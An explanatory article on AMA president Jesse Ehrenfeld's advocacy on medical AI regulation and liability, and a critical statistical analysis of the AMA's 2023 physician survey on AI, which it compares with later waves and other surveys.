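# Jesse Ehrenfeld and the AMA's 2023 survey of physicians on AI in health care

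## Who is Jesse Ehrenfeld, and what had the AMA said about AI before the survey?

Jesse Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist and specialist in medical computing who was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, from June 2023 to June 2024. In August 2023, the AMA surveyed 1,081 practising physicians about artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. The largest group, 41%, said they were equally excited and concerned. Ehrenfeld cited the results when he argued for regulation of medical AI, limits on physicians' legal responsibility when it fails, and a role for physicians in building and choosing the tools. Both he and the AMA had been making most of this argument before the survey, and the AMA had been making parts of it since 2018.

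### The AMA and its House of Delegates

The AMA lobbies Congress and federal agencies on physicians' behalf, and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, counts it among the largest physician lobbies in the country. Its policy is set by the House of Delegates, where state associations, specialty societies, the federal medical services and the AMA's own sections hold seats. A society's share of the seats depends on how many of its members also belong to the AMA, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

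The House meets twice a year, and most policy starts as a resolution from a society or an individual. Berg (2023) describes the next steps in *Doctors’ passion to reshape medicine is how AMA policy gets made*. A small panel called a reference committee holds an open hearing at which any AMA member may comment. It then recommends that the House adopt the proposal, amend it, reject it, or refer it for further study or to the Board of Trustees. The delegates debate the recommendation and vote. The elected Board carries out the result, according to an AMA guide for members.

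At the end of 2023 the AMA had 282,952 members, in a country with 1,514,092 physicians and medical students, according to AMA (2024). About 47% of the members were students or residents. Among physicians who had finished training, about one in eight belonged, counting retired members. About 80% of delegates and their alternates were established or senior physicians, compared with 43% of members. An AMA president who tells Congress what physicians want is therefore speaking for a federation of societies, and most of the people who could join the AMA itself have not. A survey of practising physicians is one way to strengthen the president's claim.

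The AMA adopted its first AI policy in June 2018 and has used "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence" since then. In the report behind the policy, the AMA's board preferred this term because it reflected "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making" when clinicians work with such methods, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. The term refers to the same technology that is usually called artificial intelligence, but it expresses the AMA's position that the software should assist physicians, not replace them.

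A year later, in 2019, the AMA took a position on liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm. According to Nashville Medical News, the AMA's policy was that developers of autonomous AI systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment were best placed to manage liability for a system failure or misdiagnosis, and "must accept this liability".

### Ehrenfeld's background

Ehrenfeld was already speaking for the AMA on AI in 2018, when he said in the announcement of its first AI policy that AI combined with a human clinician could outperform either alone. He had joined the Board of Trustees in 2014. When he became president, AMIA, the association of US medical informatics specialists, noted that he was the first board-certified clinical informatician to lead the AMA. Clinical informatics is the medical subspecialty that deals with information systems in patient care. He is also a professor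 of anesthesiology at the Medical College of Wisconsin and edits the *Journal of Medical Systems*. He told Healthcare Dive that he had spent decades leading teams that develop digital tools, including AI.

Ehrenfeld had also worked on the technical rules for AI devices before he became AMA president. He co-chairs the committee on AI at the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices. In a 2023 speech that Taschetta-Millane (2023) reported, he described working on how to apply ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to machine learning. AAMI and its British counterpart had just published joint guidance on this, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recognized it.

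Ehrenfeld took office on June 13, 2023, according to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, Inaugurated as President* (2023). The AMA had already chosen Bruce Scott, an otolaryngologist from Kentucky, to succeed him in June 2024.

### What federal rules covered in 2023

No single US regulator was in charge of medical AI. The FDA had the clearest authority because it reviews medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The agency does not usually regulate software that schedules appointments or handles billing, and it probably would not regulate a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Congress had also removed certain software functions from the device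 category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and clarified the status of clinical decision support, the programs that advise a clinician about a patient.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which was released to the public in late 2022, fell outside as well. In November 2024, the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* still described generative AI as largely unregulated in medicine unless a tool met the definition of a device.

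Software that did count as a device was hard to regulate because it can change after it goes on sale. At first the FDA accepted only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after review. From 2021 it authorized some products together with a plan for how the manufacturer might later modify them, and in April 2023 it published draft guidance on such plans. The law firm Mintz (2024) objected that these plans covered only algorithms that modify themselves. It said the FDA still had no framework for reducing bias at the design stage, testing performance before authorization or tracking patient outcomes afterwards.

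In 2017, the FDA announced a bolder program called Pre-Cert, under which it would vet software companies in advance and then review their products more lightly, or not at all where the risk to patients was low. Nine manufacturers took part in a pilot. The FDA then shelved the idea and returned to its traditional review pathways, as the AMA recounts in the same 2024 document.

### Ehrenfeld's case before the survey came out

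In the first half of 2023, while still president-elect of the AMA, Ehrenfeld appeared at an American Enterprise Institute forum with Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center. *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?*, an article by Lubell for the AMA's news service, argued that the rules for hardware devices were a poor fit for AI tools. Ehrenfeld wanted a framework that would admit only safe and clinically validated products, avoid overburdening the companies that make them, and limit physicians' liability "in appropriate ways".

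Shuren largely agreed with Ehrenfeld about the hardware but had not settled on a solution. On April 25, 2023, he had told an industry conference that the FDA might need a better pathway for software-based devices, according to Citeline's *Medcon 2023* (2023). At the forum he added that the agency was unlikely ever to have enough staff to evaluate every medical algorithm individually, and that accredited outside bodies might have to share the work.

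He also suggested four questions for physicians to ask about any AI tool. The first is whether it works, for which he wanted the kind of clinical evidence doctors expect for a drug. The second is whether insurance will pay for it, and the third is who is accountable if something goes wrong, including a data breach. The fourth is whether it will work in the physician's own practice, since a tool that improves neither outcomes nor efficiency is not worth the trouble. Better FDA review would help mainly with the first question, and only for products the FDA reviews. Payment is largely up to insurers and accountability to courts and lawmakers, while each clinic has to answer the last question for itself.

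Ehrenfeld returned most often to accountability. In his June 2023 interview with Healthcare Dive, he described a doctor whose employer, a large health system, buys an algorithm from an outside company and installs it in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. The doctor relies on the output and may not even know that the algorithm is there. Ehrenfeld argued that it would be wrong to put that doctor "on the hook" if a patient came to harm. In an AAMI interview that TechNation, a magazine for medical-equipment professionals, published after he took office, he said that liability belongs with whoever is best able to reduce the risk, which in many cases would be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organization that bought the software. This went further than the AMA's 2019 policy, which dealt with autonomous systems, because Ehrenfeld was talking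 about any algorithm on which a physician relies.

In the AMA's *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*, a video interview from his presidency, Ehrenfeld warned of a pending federal proposal to hold physicians solely liable for harm from an algorithm they had relied on. He did not name it, but the description fits a 2022 proposal from the Department of Health and Human Services under Section 1557, a federal ban on discrimination in health care. The AMA had filed comments opposing its liability provisions. Ehrenfeld's summary was broader than the proposal, which covered only discrimination by clinical algorithms, for instance through an adjustment for race.

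Ehrenfeld said in the same interview that if all the liability is put on the doctor, "it'll kill the market". When TechNation's interviewer asked whether the unsettled policy environment was holding physicians back from adopting AI, he replied that it was too early to tell. The AMA could collect evidence on what physicians would require before using these tools.

Ehrenfeld complained that physicians got very little information about how an AI tool used patients' data or how its developer had trained it, and that developers had to disclose almost nothing about products the FDA didn't regulate. The AMA therefore backed a 2023 proposal to require vendors of electronic health records (EHRs) to give physicians access to information about the AI in their products. The proposal came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal office that sets certification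 rules for EHRs.

This complaint is somewhat at odds with what Ehrenfeld hoped AI would do. He wanted physicians to use it first for notes, paperwork and other administration, and thought diagnosis was the wrong place to start. The AMA's older figures showed that about one in five physicians used AI (in the video interview he said one in five practices), mostly for back-office work such as scheduling and supply management. The FDA doesn't review most of these uses, so the new device pathway he discussed with Shuren would have done little for the tools he most wanted colleagues to adopt.

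### The lesson he drew from electronic health records

Ehrenfeld bases his argument for involving physicians largely on the national rollout of electronic health records (EHRs). In his speech at the 2023 AIMed Global Summit, a conference on AI in medicine, he described a recent patient whose record lacked a crucial piece of information, which came to light only because someone talked to the patient before the operation. He said the rollout, which the federal government had heavily subsidized more than a decade earlier, was clumsy, and that in many places the systems had still not lived up to their potential. Taschetta-Millane quotes him calling EHRs "a cautionary tale", technology created for good reasons "but largely without the direct input of physicians".

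With AI, buyers may again install a technology widely before it fits physicians' work, and leave physicians to carry the burden. Ehrenfeld thought the danger was greater this time because it can be much harder to tell whether an AI tool is working. At the AEI forum, he had predicted that most digital innovations would fail without physicians' knowledge and guidance.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. He blames subsidies that rewarded adoption, poor implementation, and the absence of physicians, but only the last of these supports giving physicians a larger part in design. He did not show in the speech that EHRs built with more physician input had turned out better. The comparison is persuasive mainly because his listeners use these systems every day.

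### From the June votes to the December release

The House of Delegates met in Chicago from June 9 to 14, 2023, and took two votes on AI. Healthcare Dive reported both among the meeting's notable results. The first, which merged three resolutions, directed the AMA to study the benefits and unforeseen consequences of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and to propose state and federal regulations, with a report due at the 2024 annual meeting. The AMA was also to work with the government to protect patients from false or misleading medical advice generated by AI, according to Robeznieks in *Educate patients about misleading AI-generated medical advice*.

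The second vote concerned insurers and began with a resolution from seven specialty societies. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and some had begun to automate the decision. The societies cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The House asked for more regulatory oversight of such systems. The AMA wanted regulators to check for up-to-date clinical criteria, reviewers with relevant expertise and no incentive to deny care, and a human examination of the patient's records before any denial.

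The survey's fieldwork followed in August. In November the Board of Trustees approved AI principles covering liability, transparency and other matters, without waiting for the report that the House had requested for 2024. The AMA published them on November 28 (Becker's Hospital Review, *AMA releases principles for AI use*) and called them the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI. The survey results came last. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2023) carried the press release on December 14, and in it the AMA referred to the principles as already issued. Ehrenfeld described the same sequence in 2024 in the AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*.

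The AMA may have had the survey answers while it drafted its principles, which it published about three months after the fieldwork, and early results could have influenced the wording. But they cannot have produced the main positions. The AMA had demanded since 2019 that developers accept liability, its call for regulation and its policy on insurers dated from June 2023, and Ehrenfeld had made his case about device rules before he became president. The survey gave the AMA numbers for a case it was already making, and some questions covered issues on which it was already lobbying, such as how much protection from liability for AI errors would matter to physicians.

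## What did the 1,081 physicians say?

The AMA ran the survey online in August 2023, using Qualtrics, and drew the sample from its own Physician Professional Data file. The AMA says the file holds education, training and practice records for more than 1.5 million US physicians, residents and medical students. The file includes nonmembers, who are the large majority of physicians, so the AMA could survey them too.

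Of the 1,081 physicians who completed the questionnaire, 420 worked in primary care and 661 were specialists. Accounts of their attitude to technology differ. Robeznieks, in *Big majority of doctors see upsides to using health care AI*, reported that 524 called themselves tech adopters and 556 tech averse, while the AMA's report described the respondents as leaning towards early adoption.

The AMA has since replaced the 2023 report at its web address with later editions, so links in old news stories now lead to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which has different numbers. AMA (2025), the report on the second survey, lists most of the 2023 results beside the new ones.

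Many of the questions came from surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022, in which the AMA asked physicians about digital health tools in general, such as video visits and remote monitoring. *Physicians' Motivations and Key Requirements for Adopting Digital Health* (AMA, 2022) lists four groups of requirements that the AMA identified from the 2016 survey: evidence that a new tool works, payment, liability and fit with the physician's practice. They nearly match the four questions that Jeffrey Shuren of the FDA recommended in 2023. The 2022 answers, published in the same report, help to separate what physicians thought about AI from what they think about any new software. The comparison is rough, because the 1,300 physicians in 2022 came from a different panel, run by the health information company WebMD.

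### Excited and concerned at once

In 2023, the AMA asked physicians how "the potential increased use of AI in your professional life" made them feel. Of those surveyed, 41% said they were equally concerned and excited, 30% were more excited than concerned, and 29% were more concerned than excited.

That 41% is about 440 people, each of whom reported both feelings, but the figure is easy to misread as one side of a split profession. The opening paragraph of the AMA's press release, *Physicians enthusiastic but cautious about health care AI*, could add to the confusion by referring to "an equal number of physicians excited and concerned". That phrase fairly describes the 30% and the 29%, but it leaves out the largest group. The release gives the 41% correctly further down, as does Mundell (2023) in *Doctors are excited, concerned about AI's role in medicine*, a report for the news agency HealthDay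 that refers to "mixed feelings".

Some physicians who felt little excitement or concern probably chose the middle answer, since no other option fit them better. A writer can also use that answer to make the result sound more positive or more negative, since 71% were at least as excited as concerned and 70% were at least as concerned as excited.

Physicians were much less worried than the public. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked US adults a nearly identical question since 2021, though about AI in "daily life" where the AMA asked about professional life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Another 36% were equally concerned and excited, not far from the physicians' 41%, so the two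 groups differed mainly in how everyone else split between concern and excitement.

The AMA also asked how much of an advantage AI tools give physicians in caring for their patients. Sixty-five percent saw at least some advantage (the AMA's 2025 edition gives the 2023 figure as 63%), but only 22% called it definite. When the AMA asked the same question about digital health tools in 2022, 93% saw an advantage and 44% called it definite. The AMA worded the question in the present tense both times, but in 2023 most respondents were not using any of the AI applications on its list, so many of them must have been judging tools they had only heard about.

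### Where they expected help and harm

Physicians next rated how they expected AI to affect 20 aspects of their work, from very harmful to very helpful. Diagnostic ability ranked highest, with 72% expecting AI to help, followed by work efficiency at 69% and clinical outcomes at 61%. Patient safety, patient convenience and care coordination were each at 56%.

More than two-thirds of the physicians thought AI would make them more efficient, but only 44% thought it would help with stress and burnout, and 40% with cognitive overload. Some evidently doubted that they would get to keep the time AI saved.

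Privacy had the worst result, with 15% of physicians expecting AI to help patient privacy, 41% expecting it to hurt and the remaining 44% expecting neither. Opinion on the patient-physician relationship was more evenly divided, with 34% expecting help and 39% expecting harm. In its press release, the AMA presented the 39% and the 41% as the areas of highest "concern". But those figures count only physicians who predicted harm, and others may worry a good deal about it without expecting it.

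When the AMA asked physicians for the single biggest opportunity for AI, 56% chose easing administrative burdens through automation. The next most common answer, adding to physicians' capacity, got 16%. The question opened by mentioning workforce shortages and burnout, which may have pushed physicians towards answers about workload. In 2022, the AMA asked a similar question about technology and virtual care but let physicians pick several answers. Administrative burdens got 57%, slightly less than monitoring patients with chronic disease (60%) and preventive care (59%). In 2023, with only one choice allowed, monitoring fell to 9% and preventive care to 5%.

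### What they were using

The AMA then listed 15 applications of AI and asked physicians which ones they currently used in their practice. Thirty-eight percent of respondents used at least one.

Physicians most often used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, but only 14% did so. Thirteen percent used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, 11% for translation, and 11% for assistive diagnosis, in which software suggests or checks a diagnosis. Only 6% used it to summarize medical research and standards of care. The AMA later put the 2023 average at 1.1 applications per physician. Since most physicians used none, those who did use AI must have averaged nearly three.

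ChatGPT had been public for less than a year but was already more widely used than anything on the list. Just over one in five respondents used it professionally, and a third used it in their personal life.

Before the survey, Ehrenfeld had been saying that one in five physicians used AI. That is close to the AMA's 2022 results, when 18% said their practice used AI for efficiency and 16% for clinical purposes. Part of the apparent doubling in use between 2022 and 2023 probably comes from a longer list of options. The 2023 question listed 15 specific products or tasks instead of two broad categories, and physicians might not otherwise have thought of some of them, such as translation, as AI.

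For each application, the AMA also asked about familiarity, relevance and enthusiasm. Physicians were most familiar with assistive diagnosis, at 50%. Although they expected AI to be good at diagnosis, only 38% were enthusiastic about that use, compared with 54% for documentation, which 74% considered relevant to their practice.

Automating prior authorization was the least familiar of the popular ideas. Of the physicians surveyed, 30% knew of it, yet 69% thought it relevant and 48% were enthusiastic. The AMA explains that the item refers to work inside the physician's practice, so the 48% wanted help preparing requests and were not endorsing the automated reviews by insurers that the House of Delegates had criticized two months before the survey.

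### Requirements for adoption

The part of the survey most closely related to the AMA's lobbying listed 18 possible requirements for adopting AI tools. Physicians rated how important each one was to adopting such tools in their own practice, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the AMA reported the share who gave a 4 or a 5. The table shows some of the results, with the 2022 ratings for digital health tools where the AMA had asked about a similar requirement.

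| Requirement | AI tools, 2023 | Digital health tools, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice or hospital and EHR vendor assure data privacy | 87% | 84% (practice or hospital only) |
| Physician is not held liable for errors of AI models | 87% | not asked |
| Standard malpractice insurance covers it | 86% | 85% |
| Works well with the physician's EHR | 84% | 85% |
| A trusted entity validates safety and efficacy and monitors them over time | 84% | 69% (validation by the FDA) |
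| Proven as good as traditional care or better | 82% | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed publications show safety and efficacy | 79% | 73% |
| Physician feels that bias in the model has been addressed | 68% | not asked |
| Physician understands the model's inputs and outputs | 62% | not asked |
| Leaders in the practice or specialty recommend it | 49% | 55% |
| Other physicians they know use it | 46% | 44% |

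Much of this has little to do with AI. When the AMA asked about video visits and remote monitoring, physicians rated insurance, privacy and a good fit with the EHR about as highly. The 86% demand for malpractice coverage shows that physicians want coverage for whatever they use, and is weak evidence that they fear AI more than other software.

The requirement on liability was new in 2023, and physicians would understandably rate it highly. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still consider the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only advises. A physician could face a malpractice suit for negligently following a flawed recommendation, or for ignoring a tool that has become part of the standard of care.

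Physicians gave insurance and freedom from liability nearly the same rating, though the two protect them differently. An insured physician can still be at fault, but the insurer pays. If the physician isn't liable, an injured patient has to seek compensation from someone else, such as the developer or the hospital. Physicians rated each requirement separately and never had to choose between them, so the result does not show how many would accept good insurance and leave the law as it is.

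The wording on validation also changed. In 2022 the AMA asked about validation by the FDA, and 69% rated it as important. In 2023 the AMA replaced the FDA with "a trusted entity" and added monitoring over time, and 84% rated this as important. A specialty society or a university hospital could count as a trusted entity, so the 84% supported independent checking, but not necessarily by a federal regulator.

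Bias and explainability ranked 14th and 15th out of 18. Both still had majorities, but they were 19 and 25 points behind privacy and liability. Physicians cared most about requirements that protect them and their patients' records, and somewhat less about whether they could follow how the model works. The explainability item may have scored lower because it used the jargon "white box" for a model whose workings a user can inspect.

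### Transparency

Explainability did better in a separate question, where the AMA listed 15 kinds of information about an AI tool and asked how useful each would be for understanding what the tool can do. Three tied for first, with 78% of physicians rating each useful: an explanation of how the AI reached its decisions, evidence that it had worked in similar practices, and information on how its performance is monitored. Slightly fewer, 76%, rated a plain statement of the tool's limits useful.

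Information about how the developer made the tool ranked last. The source and type of input data would be useful to 67% of physicians, and details of the training data to 62%. But in its press release, the AMA said about 80% of physicians wanted clear information on "the design, development, and deployment of AI tools". That figure is slightly above the highest score on the list and well above the scores for the items most directly about development. Robeznieks similarly wrote that 78% "wanted to see" the top three items, although the AMA had asked only whether they would be useful.

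While 78% of the physicians would find an explanation of AI decisions useful, only 62% rated understanding the inputs and outputs as important for adoption. Many would apparently welcome an explanation but use the tool without one, much as they prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

They also wanted the information to be short. Bullet points were the most popular format: 78% called them useful, and 75% said the same of real-world examples. A standardized label modelled on the nutrition facts on food packaging had the lowest rating, 57%.

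### A say in the decision

The AMA asked physicians how involved they would like to be in adopting AI tools in their practice. Half wanted to be consulted before a decision, and 36% wanted to be responsible for making the decision and carrying it out. Another 5% were content to hear about it afterwards, and 9% did not know.

Asked about technology decisions in general, 20% of the physicians said they had all or most of the influence in their practice, and 28% shared it equally with others. Another 32% had no direct influence, but colleagues or managers considered their opinion, and 20% had no influence at all. So 48% had a direct part in decisions about technology, while 86% wanted a part in decisions about AI. Some of the physicians whose opinions were considered already had the consultation that half of the respondents wanted, so the gap is smaller than those two numbers suggest.

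Both questions were about choosing and installing tools, so the answers are not evidence that physicians want to help develop them. A physician may want a vote on which transcription software the clinic buys without wanting to help design it.

Physicians who own their practices also seem to want more control. In the 2022 study, 63% of sole owners wanted responsibility for adopting digital health tools, compared with 23% of employed physicians. Most employed physicians (59%) wanted to be consulted.

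## How far can the figures be trusted, and did later surveys agree?

These percentages describe the 1,081 physicians who answered the survey. The AMA published little about how they came to take part, so it is hard to judge how well they represent US physicians in general. It did not say what share of those invited replied or whether it weighted the answers to match the profession, and it gave no margin of error.

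### What chance alone could do

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.41 and the survey's *n* = 1,081, the margin is about 2.9 percentage points. If the survey were such a sample, the 41% who were equally excited and concerned could represent anywhere from 38% to 44% of physicians.

Physicians who were more excited (30%) outnumbered those who were more concerned (29%) by about 11 people in the survey. The margin of error on the gap between two answers to the same question is wider than the margin on either answer. Here it is about 4.6 points, so the survey can't show which group was larger in the profession. The middle answer's 11-point lead is well outside its margin of about 5 points.

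### Who chose to answer

The formula assumes that every physician was equally likely to be sampled. But physicians who find AI interesting may be more willing to answer a voluntary online survey about it. *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, a French survey, gives this as a reason its results may overstate acceptance.

If 25% of all physicians were more excited than concerned, and they were 30% more likely than their colleagues to answer, the survey would put their share at about 30%. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin of error but would not correct this bias. The bias could also run the other way, since physicians who are angry about AI have a reason to reply too.

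Researchers can look for such bias if they publish enough detail. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* reports that 8.3% of the 7,475 physicians contacted responded, and that only 16.9% of participants were women, compared with 44.1% of German anesthesiologists and 41.9% of internists. Low response rates are common in surveys of doctors. The 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey of primary care physicians in ten countries had rates from 6% to 42%, according to SSRS's *The case for integrated primary care across 10 countries*, and the researchers weighted the answers to national benchmarks. The AMA was well placed to do the same, because its data file includes both the physicians who answered and those who did not.

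About 39% of the AMA's respondents worked in primary care, compared with 42.7% of office-based and outpatient physicians in the CDC's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*. This is mildly reassuring, but even with the right mix of specialties, the sample could still have included too many physicians who were enthusiastic about AI.

Answers to the AMA's question about new technology give some reason to suspect that the sample overrepresented early adopters. Asked to compare themselves with others in their specialty, 49% said they adopted technology before most of their peers, while only 14% said they were among the last or did so only when they had to. Part of this gap may be due to physicians overrating themselves. The remaining 37% said they adopted technology when their peers did, but the AMA grouped them with the 14% as "tech averse".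 The label is misleading because they made up nearly three-quarters of that group. The even split between "adopters" and "averse" physicians in the AMA's tables therefore does not show that half of the sample disliked technology.

An excess of adopters in the sample would not have changed the results much. Among adopters, 76% saw an advantage in AI for patient care, compared with 55% of the "averse" group. If adopters had been a third of the sample instead of nearly half, the overall figure would have fallen from 65% to 62%. This calculation does not account for the possibility that, within each group, physicians who were keener on AI were more likely to respond.

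### The mood in 2024 and 2026

The AMA repeated the survey in November 2024 and again between January 15 and February 2, 2026. In 2026 it also counted physicians who answered only part of the questionnaire, so the number of respondents varies by question. The table compares the three waves.

| | August 2023 | November 2024 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians surveyed | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,692 |
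| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| AMA's headline figure for use | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Use at least one listed application | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which applications their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Report no use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Data privacy is important for adoption | 87% | 85% or 87% | 86% |
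| Validation by a trusted entity is important | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Freedom from liability for AI errors is important | 87% | 82% | not reported |
| Want to be consulted or responsible | 86% | 83% | 85% |

The rise from 30% to 35% in physicians who were more excited than concerned is larger than chance would usually produce. For two independent random samples of these sizes, the 95% margin on the difference is about 3.9 points. The rise is just above that margin even if it was only 4 points before rounding. The further rise from 35% to 37% is within the margin, but the 7-point rise over the whole period is clearly above it.

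The timing was different for the share who saw an advantage. It rose by 4 points from 2023 to 2024, or by 3 if one uses the 68% in *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*, the AMA's press release on the second wave. Either increase is close to what chance could produce. The share who called the advantage "definite" rose more clearly over that period, from 22% to 28%. From 2024 to 2026, the total who saw an advantage rose by 7 points, about twice the margin of error.

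The AMA has not shown that the same kinds of physicians answered each time. If they did, selection bias would affect all three waves about equally and the trend would still hold.

The share of physicians with mixed feelings hardly changed, so the 2023 finding has held up well, but some worries eased. In *Opportunities & Tensions*, a set of AMA slides on the second wave, Lozovatsky (2025) reported that the share expecting AI to help rose significantly in 9 of 20 areas. It rose from 44% to 54% for stress and burnout, and from 34% to 44% for the patient-physician relationship. By 2026, more physicians expected AI to help that relationship than to harm it, reversing the 2023 result. Patient privacy was the only area where more still expected harm than help.

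In 2026 the AMA also asked about loss of skills for the first time. Seventy percent of physicians were very or somewhat concerned about it for students and residents, but only 28% were as concerned about themselves. The AMA's headline figure of 88% includes those who were "mildly" concerned.

### How many physicians use AI?

The later surveys became best known for their figures on AI use. The 2024 press release reported that 66% of physicians "currently use AI in their practice", up from 38%. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, an article for the AMA's news service, called this a 78% jump, though the rounded figures give 74%. The AMA's 2026 release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported 81%. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, a journal article, cites the rise from 38% to 66% as evidence that adoption has accelerated.

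Both of the later figures are too high as counts of known users. In 2024 the AMA added an answer for physicians who were uncertain which AI applications their practice had, and it counted them as users. A chart in its 2026 report separates the 18% who were unsure in 2024 and the 9% in 2026 from those who named at least one application. On that page the AMA describes the 81% as "awareness or use", but in its executive summary and press release it describes the figure as use.

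Without the unsure physicians, use rose from 38% to 48% and then to 72%. It still nearly doubled, and both increases are far too large to be chance. But in these corrected figures most of the growth came after November 2024 (10 points before, 24 after), whereas in the headline figures most of it came before (28 points, then 15).

Some unsure physicians were surely using AI without knowing it, so the true share of users in 2024 probably lay between 48% and 66%. Lozovatsky reported that, on other questions in the 2024 survey, 42% of physicians were not certain whether they used clinical AI tools and 54% were not certain whether they used administrative ones. The 38% from 2023 has a related problem, because that survey had no option for physicians who were unsure, and many of them presumably ticked "none of the above".

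The AMA also lengthened the list of applications from 15 to 17 in 2026, adding virtual patients for training and chatbots that give patients clinical information. These additions could raise the total only by counting physicians who used none of the other 15. Summaries of medical research and standards of care, which had been on the list since 2023, contributed much more. Their use rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Use of AI to generate chart summaries rose from 8% to 12% and then 28%. The AMA warns that its changes to the questionnaire "limit strict comparability".

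### What other surveys found about use

Surveys by other organizations are closer to the corrected figures than to the headline figures. The American Academy of Family Physicians and Rock Health, a digital health investment and research firm, surveyed 1,267 primary care physicians and other clinicians between September and early November 2024. Half had used AI for at least one purpose at work (Waldren, 2025, *Survey: half of primary care clinicians say they've used AI for work*). The AMA's figure for the same autumn was 48%, excluding physicians who were unsure.

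For its *Physicians Survey*, the polling company Verasight surveyed 839 practising US physicians in July and August 2025, recruiting them by text and email based on their credentials. 54% said they did not use any form of AI in their practice and 2% were not sure, which leaves about 44% who did. Verasight reported a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. It published more about its method than the AMA did in 2023, but it did not publish a response rate.

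That 44% is hard to reconcile with the AMA's 72% half a year later. Use was growing quickly, but the questions also differed. Verasight offered five broad categories, such as administrative tasks and clinical decision support, while the AMA listed 17 specific applications, which may have reminded physicians of tools they would otherwise have forgotten. Verasight also had no separate category for summaries of medical research, the most common use in the AMA's 2026 survey. Age explains little of the difference. Although more than half of Verasight's respondents had practised for over 20 years, the share not using AI was 44% even among those with one to five years of experience.

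Doximity, an online network to which more than 85% of US physicians belong, surveyed 3,151 physician members in two rounds. TechTarget reported that AI use rose from 47% in the spring of 2025 to 63% in the round that ended in January 2026. A company's survey of its own members on a digital topic has an obvious selection problem and probably overstates use, but the 63% is still below the AMA's 72%. Together, the surveys are evidence that use grew rapidly during 2025 and that a majority of physicians used AI by early 2026, but four in five is probably too high for that date.

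### Privacy, liability and a say in decisions

Physicians' requirements for adopting AI changed less than their use of it. Privacy stayed near the top in all three waves, though the 2024 figure is 87% in the press release and 85% in Lozovatsky's slides. Demand for validation by a trusted entity dipped slightly, then reached 88% in 2026, the highest of the figures the AMA published that year.

Freedom from liability for AI errors tied for first among physicians' requirements in 2023. Support for it fell 5 percentage points in 2024, when the margin of error was about 3 points, and several other requirements overtook it. One of these was a new item, a designated channel for feedback when something goes wrong, which 88% wanted. The 2024 release listed the top three requirements for each year, so readers comparing the lists could see that liability had dropped out of the top three, but not how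 far support had fallen. The AMA's 2026 report gives no figure for this item, although it names coverage by standard malpractice insurance among the top requirements.

The total share of physicians who wanted a part in decisions about adopting AI tools barely changed, but more of them wanted to be consulted rather than responsible. The share who wanted responsibility fell from 36% in 2023 to 31% and then 30% in later surveys. Practice owners, who tend to want more control, fell from 28% of the sample in 2023 to 23% in 2026, which may account for part of the decline.

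Physicians' actual influence fell more sharply. The share with at least an equal say in their practice's technology decisions dropped from 48% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, while the share with no influence rose from 20% to 29%. Practices do not usually change how they are run so fast, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the drop. If even half of it is real, the gap between the influence physicians want and the influence they have grew considerably. In 2024, 74% also said it was very or extremely important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools.

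### Questions about regulation

The 2023 survey had no question about which regulations physicians wanted. The AMA added one in 2024, and 47% ranked increased oversight first among the steps that would raise their trust in AI tools, according to Henry. In 2026 physicians ranked seven regulatory actions, and "clear liability frameworks" came first, with 31% putting it at the top.

In 2026 the AMA divided oversight among three options: monitoring of products after they go on sale, more oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA, and more oversight of AI tools that are not devices. These took second, third and fourth place. Physicians who wanted more oversight had to split their first choices among the three, while those who cared most about liability had one obvious option, so the ranking is not good evidence that physicians had come to care more about liability than oversight.

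The ranking was also fairly close. If physicians had ranked the seven actions at random, each would have averaged about 4. Liability frameworks averaged 3.0, monitoring after sale 3.4 and device oversight 3.6, while requirements to tell patients about AI use came last at 4.8. Because the question asked everyone to rank the actions, even physicians who wanted no new regulation contributed to the result. A "clear" framework could also assign liability to physicians as easily as to developers, so this answer does not repeat the 2023 demand for protection.

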